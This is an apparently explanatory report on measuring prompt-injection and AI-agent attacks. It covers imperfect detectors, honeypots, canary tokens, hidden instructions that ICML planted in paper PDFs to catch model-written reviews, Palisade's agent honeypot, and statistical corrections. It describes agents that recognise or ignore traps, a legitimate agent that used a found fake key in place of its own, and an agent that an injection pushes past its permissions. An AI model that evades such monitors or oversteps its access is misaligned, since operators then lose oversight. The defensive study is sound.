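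Shire and Kim's results suggest that false alarms on harmless prompts are a real risk. They collected 872 harmless prompts about security and related subjects from public datasets, and 198 of them contained terms associated with overriding instructions. The simplest model they trained, which scores the words in a prompt, gave 0.85 out of 1 to a request for help writing hijack-resistant instructions for a legal research tool. A stricter threshold would remove only some of these errors, because the DeBERTa model gave at least 0.9 to about a third of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks. An operator should therefore read the flagged requests before closing an account, and should not count a repeated alarm on the same text as new evidence.

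An operator can conclude that someone is attacking the service without identifying a culprit. But the 17% chance in the worked example can't be evidence for that conclusion, because it already assumes that one request in 10,000 is an attack. The operator has to compare the alarms with those the detector would produce if nobody were attacking. The next table makes this comparison for a service with a million requests a month, using the same 20% recall and the same reviewer.

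| | Month with no attacks | Month with 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms, false positive rate 0.01% | 100 | 120 |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 1 | 19 |
| Alarms, false positive rate 1% | 10,000 | about 10,020 |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 100 | 118 |

The raw count is weak evidence even at the lower false positive rate. Chance alone would produce 120 or more alarms in about 3% of months without attacks, and a false positive rate of 0.012% instead of 0.01% would account for all 20 extra alarms. Reviewing the alarms gives much clearer evidence, because it confirms 19 attacks in a month when review errors alone would produce about one confirmation. At a false positive rate of 1%, the reviewer has to read about 10,000 alarms, and the result is still ambiguous.

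One confirmed alarm may not be enough to show that the service is under attack. In a month with no attacks, a reviewer with a 1% error rate has a 63% chance of wrongly confirming at least one of the 100 false alarms. A single case can be enough if it is hard to misjudge, such as a hidden instruction to send a user's files to a stranger. When cases are less obvious, several confirmed attempts with the same wording or aim are more convincing than one, unless they have a harmless source, such as a class exercise.

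### What silence rules out

Almost all requests that raise no alarm are harmless, but mainly because almost all requests are harmless. In the worked example, 99.99% of both groups are harmless. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. Intrusions are so rare that an unflagged event is almost certain to be harmless whatever the detector's recall, even if the detector never raises an alarm.

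Silence is informative about a single item only when recall is high. With 99% recall, silence cuts the odds of an attack to about a hundredth of their previous value, compared with about four-fifths when recall is 20%. An operator therefore can't use a low-recall tripwire to confirm that a particular document is safe to give to an agent.

Silence over many attempts can be stronger evidence, but only about attacks the detector could have caught. In the earlier example, 90% of campaigns use a style the detector never flags, so silence cuts the odds of a campaign by about a tenth, whether the attacker makes ten attempts or 1,000.

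Complete silence on a busy service is suspicious. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% should raise about 100 false alarms for every million harmless requests. If it raises none, then probably either the detector or its log has stopped working, or its false positive rate is far lower than the operator thought. Sending the detector a known attack would show whether it still works.

### Why public records contain few prompt injections

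The low count of prompt injections in public records poses the same problem for the whole industry. OWASP's August 2026 list ranks prompt injection first despite that low count. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Invicti, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639. OWASP then gave a practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight in the ranking and the incidents one-quarter.

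OWASP's explanation, called the "defense effect", is that security teams stop most injections. Invicti goes further and says that low incident counts mean the defences are working. Advait Patel, a security engineer, gave ReversingLabs a similar explanation. He also noted that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm.

A low count is about equally likely if defences stop most attacks, if attacks are rare, or if successful attacks go unnoticed. The likelihood ratio between any two of these explanations is therefore near 1, so the count gives little reason to prefer one over another.

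Other entries on the list make the defence effect less convincing as a complete explanation. Sensitive information disclosure came second, and its vote and incident record agreed closely, though security teams presumably work hard to prevent leaks too. Misinformation showed the opposite pattern to prompt injection, ranking near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. This may be because users can see a wrong answer but may never see an instruction hidden in a web page. Some incidents may also be misclassified, because a prompt injection can cause a leak and whoever records the incident may know only about the leak.

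Better evidence could separate the explanations, because each predicts something different.

| Evidence | Few attacks | Many attacks, mostly stopped | Many successful attacks, mostly unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed attempts in the logs of well-monitored services | Few | Many | Many, if the monitoring can recognise them |
| Successful attacks in a random sample of unflagged traffic | Few | Few | More than the incident record suggests |
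| Harm at services with weak defences, after close investigation | Little | Much | Much |
| Number of recorded incidents after logging improves | Little change | Little change | Rises |

The last row is hard to interpret because attacks may increase while logging improves. Checking a random sample of unflagged traffic avoids that problem, although the sample may need to be large if attacks are rare. The logs of well-monitored services are the most direct test of OWASP's explanation. If defences are stopping many injections, operators should have records of the stopped attempts, even though these never reached a public database.

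## Honeypots, canaries and hidden instructions as alarms

The detectors described so far have to pick attacks out of ordinary traffic, so harmless traffic that resembles an attack causes false alarms. An operator can avoid many of these false alarms by planting something that innocent people have no reason to touch and raising an alarm whenever someone touches it.

### Three kinds of planted alarm

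A honeypot is a decoy system, such as a server that looks poorly protected but holds nothing of value and records what its visitors do. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, trace the practice to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker who had broken into Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

A canary token, or honeytoken, is a smaller decoy inside a real system, such as a file, a password or a string of text. Nobody needs it for their work, so anyone who uses a decoy password has probably been searching where they shouldn't.

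An integrity check monitors real files instead of decoys. Tripwire, a program that Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford released at Purdue University in 1992, computes a digital fingerprint of each important file on a computer. It later recomputes the fingerprints and reports any file that has changed, however the intruder got in. It misses intruders who only read files, and routine software updates trigger alarms unless an administrator records the new fingerprints.

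Planted alarms can have very low recall because most attackers never encounter them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore advise against relying on honeypots alone, but they expect "near-zero false positives" because a honeypot has no legitimate users. If 1% of intruders try a fake password, compared with one harmless user in a million, an alarm multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 10,000. That is five times as much as an alarm from the earlier detector with 20% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate. Alarms that provide strong evidence are valuable to security teams, which receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and leave 67% of them unread, according to a study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite.

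Attackers also can't easily practice evading canary tokens, because they can only find out whether a password is real by using it, and using a fake one sets off the alarm.

Recall depends heavily on where the decoy is. In one study, all 120 professional testers who explored a network containing honeypots interacted with them, even when the researchers had warned them about decoys. Chee (2026) reports in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* that AI models often fall for decoys too. But an attacker with an easier route may never see the decoy. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) ran a small AI agent on a mock database that leaked a real access key and had decoys elsewhere. In both sessions with decoys, the agent took the real key, copied the records and touched no decoy.

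Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model, 20 in each of three set-ups.

| Set-up | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which the system detected the agent and cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 | 0 |
| Real key removed | 0 | 0 |
| Fake key in its place | 0 | 19 |

The fake key revealed the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions, but it prevented no additional thefts because removing the real key had already prevented them all. Ghifiardi told the agent where to look, so recall would probably be lower against an attacker who had to search for the key.

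An alarm is useful only if the response comes in time. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) notes that defenders have less time to react as AI agents speed up attacks. An automatic response can help. In a cloud test, Ghifiardi's system refused an attacker's request for data within about 0.3 seconds after the attacker began logging in to a decoy, while a legitimate user's requests kept working.

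### Hidden instructions in conference papers

A planted instruction can reveal that a language model has read a document. The organisers of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, used this method to find reviewers who had broken a promise not to use language models. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe the operation in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*.

Reviewers worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews. The organisers assigned Policy A only to people who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

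The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. A human reader wouldn't normally see the instruction, so a review containing both phrases had probably come from a model. Someone checked every flagged review by hand to make sure the reviewer wasn't just mentioning the hidden text.

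The method builds on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which explains how to limit false accusations. A detector that looks for a style typical of language models will repeatedly accuse a person who happens to write that way. Rao and colleagues' method instead checks for a phrase that the organisers draw at random from a list of W phrases. If a human-written review contains m of those phrases, the chance that it contains the drawn one is m/W, whatever the reviewer's style, because the draw is independent of what they write.

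The list of terms has to be long to keep accidental matches rare. In one test, Rao and colleagues checked 1,000 rare technical terms against 10,022 reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The average review contained 4.6 of the terms, so the expected rate of accidental matches was 4.6 in 1,000, or 0.46%. They found matches in about 0.4% of reviews, which would mean roughly 40 false accusations.

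ICML's 170,000 phrases form about 14 billion pairs. A human-written review that contained ten of the phrases would contain 45 pairs, so its chance of matching the chosen pair would be about one in 320 million. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.0001 of wrongly flagging at least one review under Policy A. This is a family-wise error rate, which covers all the reviews together, whereas a false positive rate applies to each review. It accounts for chance matches but not for a reviewer who sees the hidden phrases and repeats them, which is why the manual check mattered.

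The organisers found 795 reviews that broke the rule, about 1% of all reviews, written by 506 people. They removed those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 of the offenders were "reciprocal reviewers", who were reviewing on behalf of their own submissions. The 1% figure understates how common violations were among people who had promised not to use a model, since the total also includes reviews under Policy B.

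Agarwal and colleagues say the method is easy to get around, especially once people know about it. It was public for almost the whole review period. They write that it "may only catch some of the most egregious and careless uses", in which a reviewer gives a model the PDF and pastes its answer into the review form. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Recall may therefore have been around 80% for pasted reviews but close to zero for reviews that people wrote themselves after asking a model for ideas.

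Only 51 of the 506 reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged. If a reviewer pasted all four of their reviews and each had an 80% chance of detection, the organisers would flag at least three 82% of the time. So most of the 506 probably didn't paste all their reviews. They may have written some themselves, or used a model in ways the method couldn't detect.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used hidden instructions later in 2026 and unintentionally misled a reviewer. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how Sören Auer, a computer scientist, rejected a paper after noticing hidden text that he thought its authors had planted. He changed his mind only after finding hidden text in a second paper. Auer objects that the method treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort,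 says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support".

It's also unclear whether ICML's protection against false accusations applies at NeurIPS. One of the telltale phrases The Transmitter quotes is "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. Accidental matches would still be rare if the phrases were picked at random from a long list, but the NeurIPS organisers declined to discuss the details.

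### A honeypot for AI hackers

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a honeypot, a set of decoy servers, built to find out whether AI agents were attacking servers on their own. Reworr and Volkov, of Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, placed the servers at ten internet addresses in various countries. The servers accepted SSH, a standard way of logging in to a remote computer. The researchers gave them sensitive-sounding names and listed them on search engines that hackers use to find targets. In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and the researchers judged that eight may have come from AI agents.

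The researchers had to separate AI agents from both simple bots and people. To rule out bots, they planted messages asking visitors to do something that required understanding language, such as answering a basic question in an unusual command. A bot running a fixed script can't do that, but a person can, so they also measured how long visitors took to reply. In laboratory tests, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, whereas people needed several seconds to read and type. Both tests were necessary because most ordinary bots replied as quickly as the agents.

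One visitor who followed a planted instruction often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought the visitor was probably a person, though it could have been a slow agent. They later called visitors who passed the language test "potential" agents and those who also replied quickly enough "confirmed" agents. Palisade Research's public dashboard for the project, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, and a report by Mittelsteadt and colleagues give later totals.

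| Date | Attempts | Potential AI agents | Confirmed AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | At least 1 |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

The 14 seem to be attempts rather than separate attackers. According to the dashboard, they came from seven internet addresses, and six of the attempts came from two neighbouring addresses. There may have been seven attackers or fewer.

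Reworr's post about the project, *Hunting for AI Hackers*, concluded that AI hacking agents were "real but rare". Mittelsteadt and colleagues inferred that such agents were not yet a significant force, but noted that the honeypot covers little of the internet. Without an estimate of recall, the count is weak evidence for either conclusion. Reworr's post lists estimating recall and precision as future work.

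Recall may also have fallen since the project began, because developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem and cites a test in which an attack agent identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt described what to look for, and 19% of the time when it didn't. The honeypot's count of potential agents didn't rise between December 2025 and early 2026. That could mean that few agents visited, or that those that did ignored the instructions or recognised the trap.

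Pasquini and colleagues propose a trap that doesn't depend on an agent obeying a hidden instruction. For example, a decoy service might require a written explanation of a change before it releases a password. The wording of that explanation helps to identify the model behind the agent. In tests with 15 candidate models, the method picked the right one about 90% of the time, using both the wording and any model name the agent gave. This could reveal agents that Palisade's original honeypot would miss, but only if they reach the decoy and want what it offers.

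### Innocent visitors

The claim of near-zero false positives depends on nobody having a legitimate reason to touch a decoy. An alarm is good evidence that someone touched the decoy, but not always that they meant harm.

Curious employees can cause false alarms. Suppose a company with 10,000 staff plants a file that seems to list everyone's salary, and one employee in 1,000 opens it each year. That produces 100 false alarms per decade. If an intruder gets in once every five years and has a 50% chance of opening the file, there will be an average of one real alarm per decade, so about 99% of alarms will be false. A fake administrator password would be a better canary, because an employee would have to find it and then deliberately use it.

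Security researchers may behave exactly like attackers. The 120 testers who interacted with decoys are evidence of high recall, but a company that hires such testers will get alarms that don't indicate a hostile intruder. It can prepare by recording the time of each test and the accounts the testers use. Independent researchers who scan the internet are harder to recognise in advance.

Search crawlers follow links automatically, so a visit to a decoy web page is weak evidence of an attack. The operator can list the page in robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a site that crawlers should avoid, as Ghifiardi did with one decoy. Some crawlers may still ignore the file. A stricter rule would be to raise an alarm only if a visitor tries to log in with a planted password. Some of the millions of contacts that Palisade counted as attempts may have been harmless scans. Such scans wouldn't affect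 its count of potential AI agents much, since an ordinary scanner can't follow a written instruction.

In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) describes honeypot visitors who repeatedly send that question to find open language models, "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them". The operator would probably object to this use, but shouldn't count every such request as an attempted break-in.

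AI agents weaken the assumption that only attackers will use a decoy, because they may use whatever looks helpful. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but found a fake one and used that instead. The system treated it as an attacker and cut it off. Ghifiardi recommends treating such an alarm as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding in ways that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block used in these tests.

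An agent may also reach a decoy because of an indirect prompt injection that its user never saw. If the injection leads an employee's agent to use a canary password, the alarm correctly reveals an attack, but the attacker is whoever planted the injection, not the employee. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys where none of a company's agents is allowed to go. An alarm would then show that an agent had exceeded its permissions, but the cause could be an outside attacker, a malicious employee or a fault in the agent itself.

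ICML had less trouble identifying the person responsible, because the planted phrases had to appear in a review someone had submitted. But the phrases showed only that a model had helped write the review, which was a violation because of the reviewer's promise under Policy A.

Visitors to a honeypot can also be victims. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a honeypot that posed as a language model server. Someone else had included it in a collection of "free" AI services, and it received a real coding agent's session, including the agent's history and the output of commands that listed files. The person using the agent may have thought they had found a free model.

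Attackers can also deliberately create false alarms. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a case in which attackers fed the web addresses of legitimate security companies into research honeypots, and other organisations then blocked those companies. Honeypot operators should therefore check their data before sharing it. Anyone who scans the web for prompt injections also has to separate attacks from the honeypot prompts that some sites plant for AI agents.

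### What the count leaves out

The number of alarms from a decoy depends on how many attackers there are, what share of them reach the decoy, and what share of those set it off. As with other detectors, the number of alarms alone is therefore not enough to estimate the number of attackers.

Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that their decoys received a narrow slice of internet traffic and would probably miss attackers who choose valuable targets. Such attackers have little reason to visit random servers with weak passwords. One targeted campaign took place while the honeypot was running. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that had used Anthropic's Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state.

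Palisade's count from early 2026 is a poor guide to how common AI attacks are now. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that between March and May 2026, decoy AI servers caught three operators using the servers' models to power hacking tools, two of which were autonomous. Palisade's decoys offered no AI model, so they wouldn't have attracted anyone looking for one. In December 2026, Marc David wrote in *ARTEX Honeypots* that criminals were using ARTEX, an open-source AI agent that tests systems for weaknesses.

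A count can also change because the operator moves or adds decoys. If Palisade had placed its servers at 1,000 addresses instead of ten, it would probably have caught more AI agents, even with the same number of attackers on the internet.

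## Estimating how common attacks are from incomplete detections

An operator who knows a detector's recall and false positive rate can estimate the number of attacks from the number of alarms. Epidemiologists do the same when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The arithmetic is simple, but operators rarely know either rate for live traffic.

### Correcting for misses and false alarms

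Let p be the prevalence of attacks, r the detector's recall, f its false positive rate, and q the share of all items that it flags. The flagged items include real attacks, which make up p × r of all items, and harmless ones, which make up (1 − p) × f. Therefore:

q = p r + (1 − p) f

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and derived the correction. Subtracting f removes the false alarms, and dividing by r − f makes up for the misses. The formula doesn't work if r equals f, because the detector then flags harmless items at the same rate as attacks.

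In the worked example, the detector flags 300 of 1,000,000 requests, so q is 0.03%. The table gives the estimated number of attacks under different assumptions about the detector.

| False positive rate | Recall 5% | Recall 10% | Recall 20% | Recall 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 600 |
| 0.01% | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 0.02% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 200 |
| 0.03% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

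If the operator knew that recall was 20% and the false positive rate was 0.01%, chance variation in the number of alarms would move the estimate of 1,000 attacks by only about 170 either way. Errors in the two rates matter far more. If the operator instead assumed a false positive rate of 0.04%, the estimate would be about −500 attacks, which is impossible, so at least one of the assumed rates would have to be wrong.

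A poorly measured false positive rate can make the corrected figure almost useless. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example from East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant women surveyed (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the false positive rate, which an earlier study had measured on 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

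False positives also dominate the error at Pinterest, which uses a language model to label a daily sample of its content. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags is harmless. Missing a tenth of the violations would lower the estimate by only a tenth. That reasoning suits a labelling model with high recall, but an operator who can't tell whether a tripwire's recall is 5% or 20% may get an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four, even before accounting for false alarms.

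The correction matters less when the thing being counted is common and the detector is good. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) uses it to estimate how many "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents, have security vulnerabilities. Its classifier, with 82.5% recall, flagged 26.1% of skills, and the corrected figure was 26.5% because misses and false alarms almost cancelled out.

### Recall on live traffic

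Edwards and colleagues stress that the error rates have to apply to the population under study. Recall measured on a benchmark often fails this requirement. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 97.5% of jailbreaks but only 71.4% of indirect injections. The recall of Protect AI's classifier varied much more, from 86% in one of the tests described earlier to 8% in another. An operator with 200 confirmed detections from that classifier would estimate about 230 attacks using the first figure and 2,500 using the second.

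In the formula, r is the detector's average recall on the mix of attacks the service received that month. Nobody can look up this average, and it can change from month to month.

Pinterest measures its labelling model's error rates on random samples of the same traffic that the model labels. This avoids the benchmark problem, but it needs very large samples when attacks are rare. In the worked example, a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about ten attacks, and the detector would flag about two of them. Two out of ten is compatible with a recall from about 6% to 51%.

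### Lower bounds and ranges

Reading the flagged requests removes one of the two unknowns, how many alarms are false. If a reviewer reads all 300 flagged requests and confirms 200 as attacks, the service received at least 200 attacks, whatever the detector's recall. This lower bound assumes only that the confirmations are correct. Counts of web pages found to contain prompt injections are lower bounds of the same kind.

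An operator with too many alarms to read can review a random sample. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 of the 300 alarms and confirms that 67 are attacks. The 95% range for the whole set is then about 180 to 220 attacks, so 180 is a cautious lower bound. Meta's *Precision* explains that the company samples removed content in this way. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook were correct, and about 92% on Instagram. A total of Facebook removals therefore needs to be reduced by roughly 9% before it is used as a lower bound on violations.

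To estimate the total number of attacks, rather than just a lower bound, the operator divides the number of confirmed attacks by the detector's recall. If recall is between 5% and 40%, then 200 confirmed attacks imply a total between 500 and 4,000. The upper end depends on the lowest recall the operator considers plausible. If recall could be as low as 1%, the upper end would be 20,000, and the operator can't rule that out from the alarms alone.

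Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, calculated such a range for a detector of ordinary faults. They compared automatic checks with human review on generated test conversations with an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch, the checks caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found. If checks with a recall of 18% to 22% and a false positive rate of zero to 5% flagged 10% of conversations, the true share of faulty conversations could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. Zhang and colleagues present this range as a rough illustration because they hadn't measured the false positive rate.

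In another batch, the checks flagged none of 100 conversations, although reviewers found 23 distinct defects. No correction can turn zero flags into a positive estimate. The coffee agent's checks responded only to crashes and violations of a few fixed rules, so they could have missed any number of other faults.

### Audit samples

An operator can estimate how many attacks a detector missed by closely checking a random sample of unflagged items, called an audit sample. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 unflagged requests and find no attacks. If a share m of unflagged requests were attacks, the chance of finding none would be (1 − m)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 0.1%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that there are at most about 1,000 missed attacks per million unflagged requests. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the 95% upper limit on m is about 3/n after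 n checks that find no attacks.

Together with the 200 confirmed detections, this audit puts the total between 200 and about 1,200. It also implies that the detector's recall is at least 17%, which alarms alone could not have shown, however many there were. Zhang and colleagues used the same rule to find an upper limit on recall. The coffee agent's checks caught none of the 23 defects, so their recall on defects of that kind was probably no higher than 13%.

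Finding no missed attacks in an audit of this size is weak evidence that a detector misses none. The worked example has 800 missed attacks, and a sample of 3,000 would still contain none of them about 9% of the time. If reviewers found three, the 95% range would run from about 200 to 2,900 missed attacks per million. If they found none, they would need 30,000 checks to lower the upper limit to 100 per million.

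Pinterest gets more from each check by sampling unevenly. It is more likely to sample items with many views and a high risk score from its safety models, and it weights each sampled item to compensate. An AI company could similarly audit one in ten of the requests that scored just below its threshold and one in 1,000 of the rest. Each attack found in the first group would count as ten attacks, and each found in the second as 1,000.

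Dobi and colleagues found that using risk scores to choose samples raised the share of violating items in them by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, this narrowed the margin of error by 46%, but relying on the scores too heavily made it wider than before. Uneven sampling would help less with attacks in a detector's blind spots, because those attacks get the same low scores as harmless requests. The audit would find few of them, and each one found would add 1,000 to the estimate.

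Reviewers' errors also affect the estimate. A reviewer who mislabels one harmless request in 1,000 would report about three attacks in a sample of 3,000 that contained none. A second person can catch these false reports by rechecking them, but that won't reveal attacks the first reviewer missed. When two people independently reviewed 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, they marked 15 and 9 as defective and agreed on only eight. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. The limit from an audit therefore applies only to attacks that a reviewer would recognise.

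Labelling with language models makes large audits cheaper. Pinterest's model costs about 95% less per label than human review. But if the labelling model misses the same attacks as the detector, the audit will wrongly indicate that the detector missed nothing.

### Comparing two detectors

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a later catch.

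Suppose detectors A and B run on the same traffic and a reviewer checks their alarms. A has found 200 attacks, B has found 150, and 30 appear on both lists. B therefore caught 30 of A's 200 attacks, or 15%. If B also catches 15% of all attacks, its 150 detections imply a total of 1,000:

200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

Together, the detectors found 320 different attacks, so the estimate implies that both missed another 680. This method doesn't require knowing either detector's recall in advance.

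Mellou, Saranti-Papasaranti and colleagues (2018), in *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis*, used this method on two national disease registers. Doctors had reported 3,161 cases to one and microbiologists 3,444 to the other, with 1,809 in both. Together the registers held 4,796 different cases, and the researchers estimated a true total of 6,017. That total covers only laboratory-confirmed cases, because people who fell ill but were never tested could not appear in either register.

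The method assumes that B is no more likely to catch an attack that A caught than one that A missed. This is unlikely to hold if both detectors look for suspicious wording. Suppose the service also received 1,000 attacks in a style that neither detector flags. The lists and their overlap would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 1,000 when the true total was 2,000. Even without a complete blind spot, if the detectors tend to catch the same attacks, their lists will overlap more than the method assumes and the estimate will be too low.

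Detectors that specialise in different styles of attack have fewer detections in common than independent detectors would, which makes the estimate too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that testing whether two lists are independent requires a third list. Mellou and colleagues judged their registers independent, but their calculation relied on an estimate of how many cases were missing from both.

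Capture-recapture estimates can be far too low when detectors fail together, as an experiment with AI agents' activity logs shows. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, simultaneously shut down the relays carrying two logs, while a separate ledger recorded every action. The average run had about 330 actions, of which about 56 were missing from both logs. The estimate from the two logs was 54 actions too low on average, so it accounted for almost none of the missing actions. Its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs.

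Theodoro then added a different kind of record, the final state of the system the agents had worked on. This record misses actions that an agent later undid, but a log outage doesn't affect it. With it, the interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, not counting 23 others that Theodoro excluded because of data problems. This is another reason to pair a text detector with a rule on failed tool calls.

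Even a well-chosen pair can give misleading estimates without any sign of a problem. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose slightly more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was hardly any wider than before.

The operator also has to match the two lists correctly. If the operator matched only 15 of the 30 shared attacks, the estimate would double to 2,000. Wrongly matching different attacks would lower the estimate. Theodoro got reliable results by matching actions on an exact identifier, but much worse results in some tests by matching on what the action did.

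Anne Chao, a statistician, derived a lower bound in 1987 that allows some individuals to be harder to catch than others. As *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) states it, the bound is:

n + c₁² / (2c₂)

Here n is the number of different individuals observed, c₁ the number observed exactly once, and c₂ the number observed exactly twice. If many individuals were observed once and few were observed twice, many others were probably never observed. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) describes how ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species a survey missed.

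The bound works best when each individual has many chances to appear, as accounts that send many requests do. Suppose reviewers confirm attacks from 100 accounts, of which 70 have one confirmed attack, 20 have two and 10 have more. The formula gives 100 + 70² / 40, or about 220 hostile accounts. Accounts that use a style the detector never flags would raise the true total, so 220 would still be a lower bound.

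The estimate stops being a lower bound if the operator closes accounts after the first alarm, because few accounts then stay open long enough to trigger a second. If closures left 95 accounts with one confirmed attack and five with two, the formula would give a total of about 1,000 attacking accounts from the same 100 observed.

With only two detectors, the added term has to be halved. In the earlier example, 290 attacks were caught by exactly one detector and 30 by both, so the estimate is 320 + 701, or 1,021. This is slightly above the simple estimate of 1,000 because Chao's formula treats the detectors as equally sensitive. With two detectors, the formula is therefore no more conservative than the simple method. Mellou and colleagues also found that the two methods gave similar answers.

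### Removal counts and prevalence on social media

Social media companies have published both detection counts and sample-based estimates for years, and the two can move independently. Meta's *Content actioned* gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. Once Meta identifies the link, it removes all 10 million posts, and the count of removed content jumps. The increase mainly reflects the spammers' choice of a crude, easily detected attack. The count could fall sharply the next month even if Meta's detection improved.

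Meta instead estimates prevalence by taking a random sample of views and having reviewers label what people saw. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one (Facebook, 2019). Because the sample doesn't depend on detectors or user reports, it includes violations that nobody had noticed. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta estimated that violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook.

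YouTube publishes a similar figure, the Violative View Rate, which is estimated from a sample and excludes spam. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* introduced the rate and reported that the company had removed more than 83 million videos since 2018, but that total is a poor measure of what viewers saw. In the sample, 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views in the last quarter of 2020 were of violating videos. By the last quarter of 2024, the rate had fallen to 8 or 9 in 10,000, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*.

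Some published percentages can be mistaken for recall. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% is a share of the ads Meta removed. Neither number includes scam ads that both Meta and its users missed, so Meta's recall could be much lower.

Sample-based estimates still depend on the rules and how reviewers apply them. The measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and procedures. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a slight increase in the Violative View Rate after YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling.

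An AI company could estimate how common prompt injections are by sampling the pages its agents read. If it sampled before its filter removed anything, it would learn how often its agents encounter attacks. Sampling after the filter would show how many attacks reach the model, which is closer to what Meta and YouTube publish.

### What to count

The same attacks can produce very different rates depending on the unit. The table shows invented data for one month at a service whose agents browse the web.

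| Unit | Number affected by an injection | Total | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page reads | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Different pages | 240 | 400,000 | 0.06% |
| Hosts (websites) | 10 | 20,000 | 0.05% |
| User accounts | 600 | 50,000 | 1.2% |

An agent has a 0.1% chance of reading an injection each time it opens a page, but 1.2% of users had an agent that read at least one. All ten hosts might belong to one attacker, so none of these rows gives the number of campaigns. Dobi and colleagues similarly distinguish the share of views that go to violating content from the share of users who see any of it. Estimating the share of users requires data on individual users.

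Counting rules can differ even within one company. If Meta removes a Facebook post with four photos, it counts five pieces of content, one for the post and one for each photo. The same post on Instagram counts as one. Denominators can also change. Combs (2026), in *YouTube to change how it counts video views*, reported that YouTube expected many creators' view counts to rise under a new definition of a view. This could change a rate per view even if people watched the same videos.

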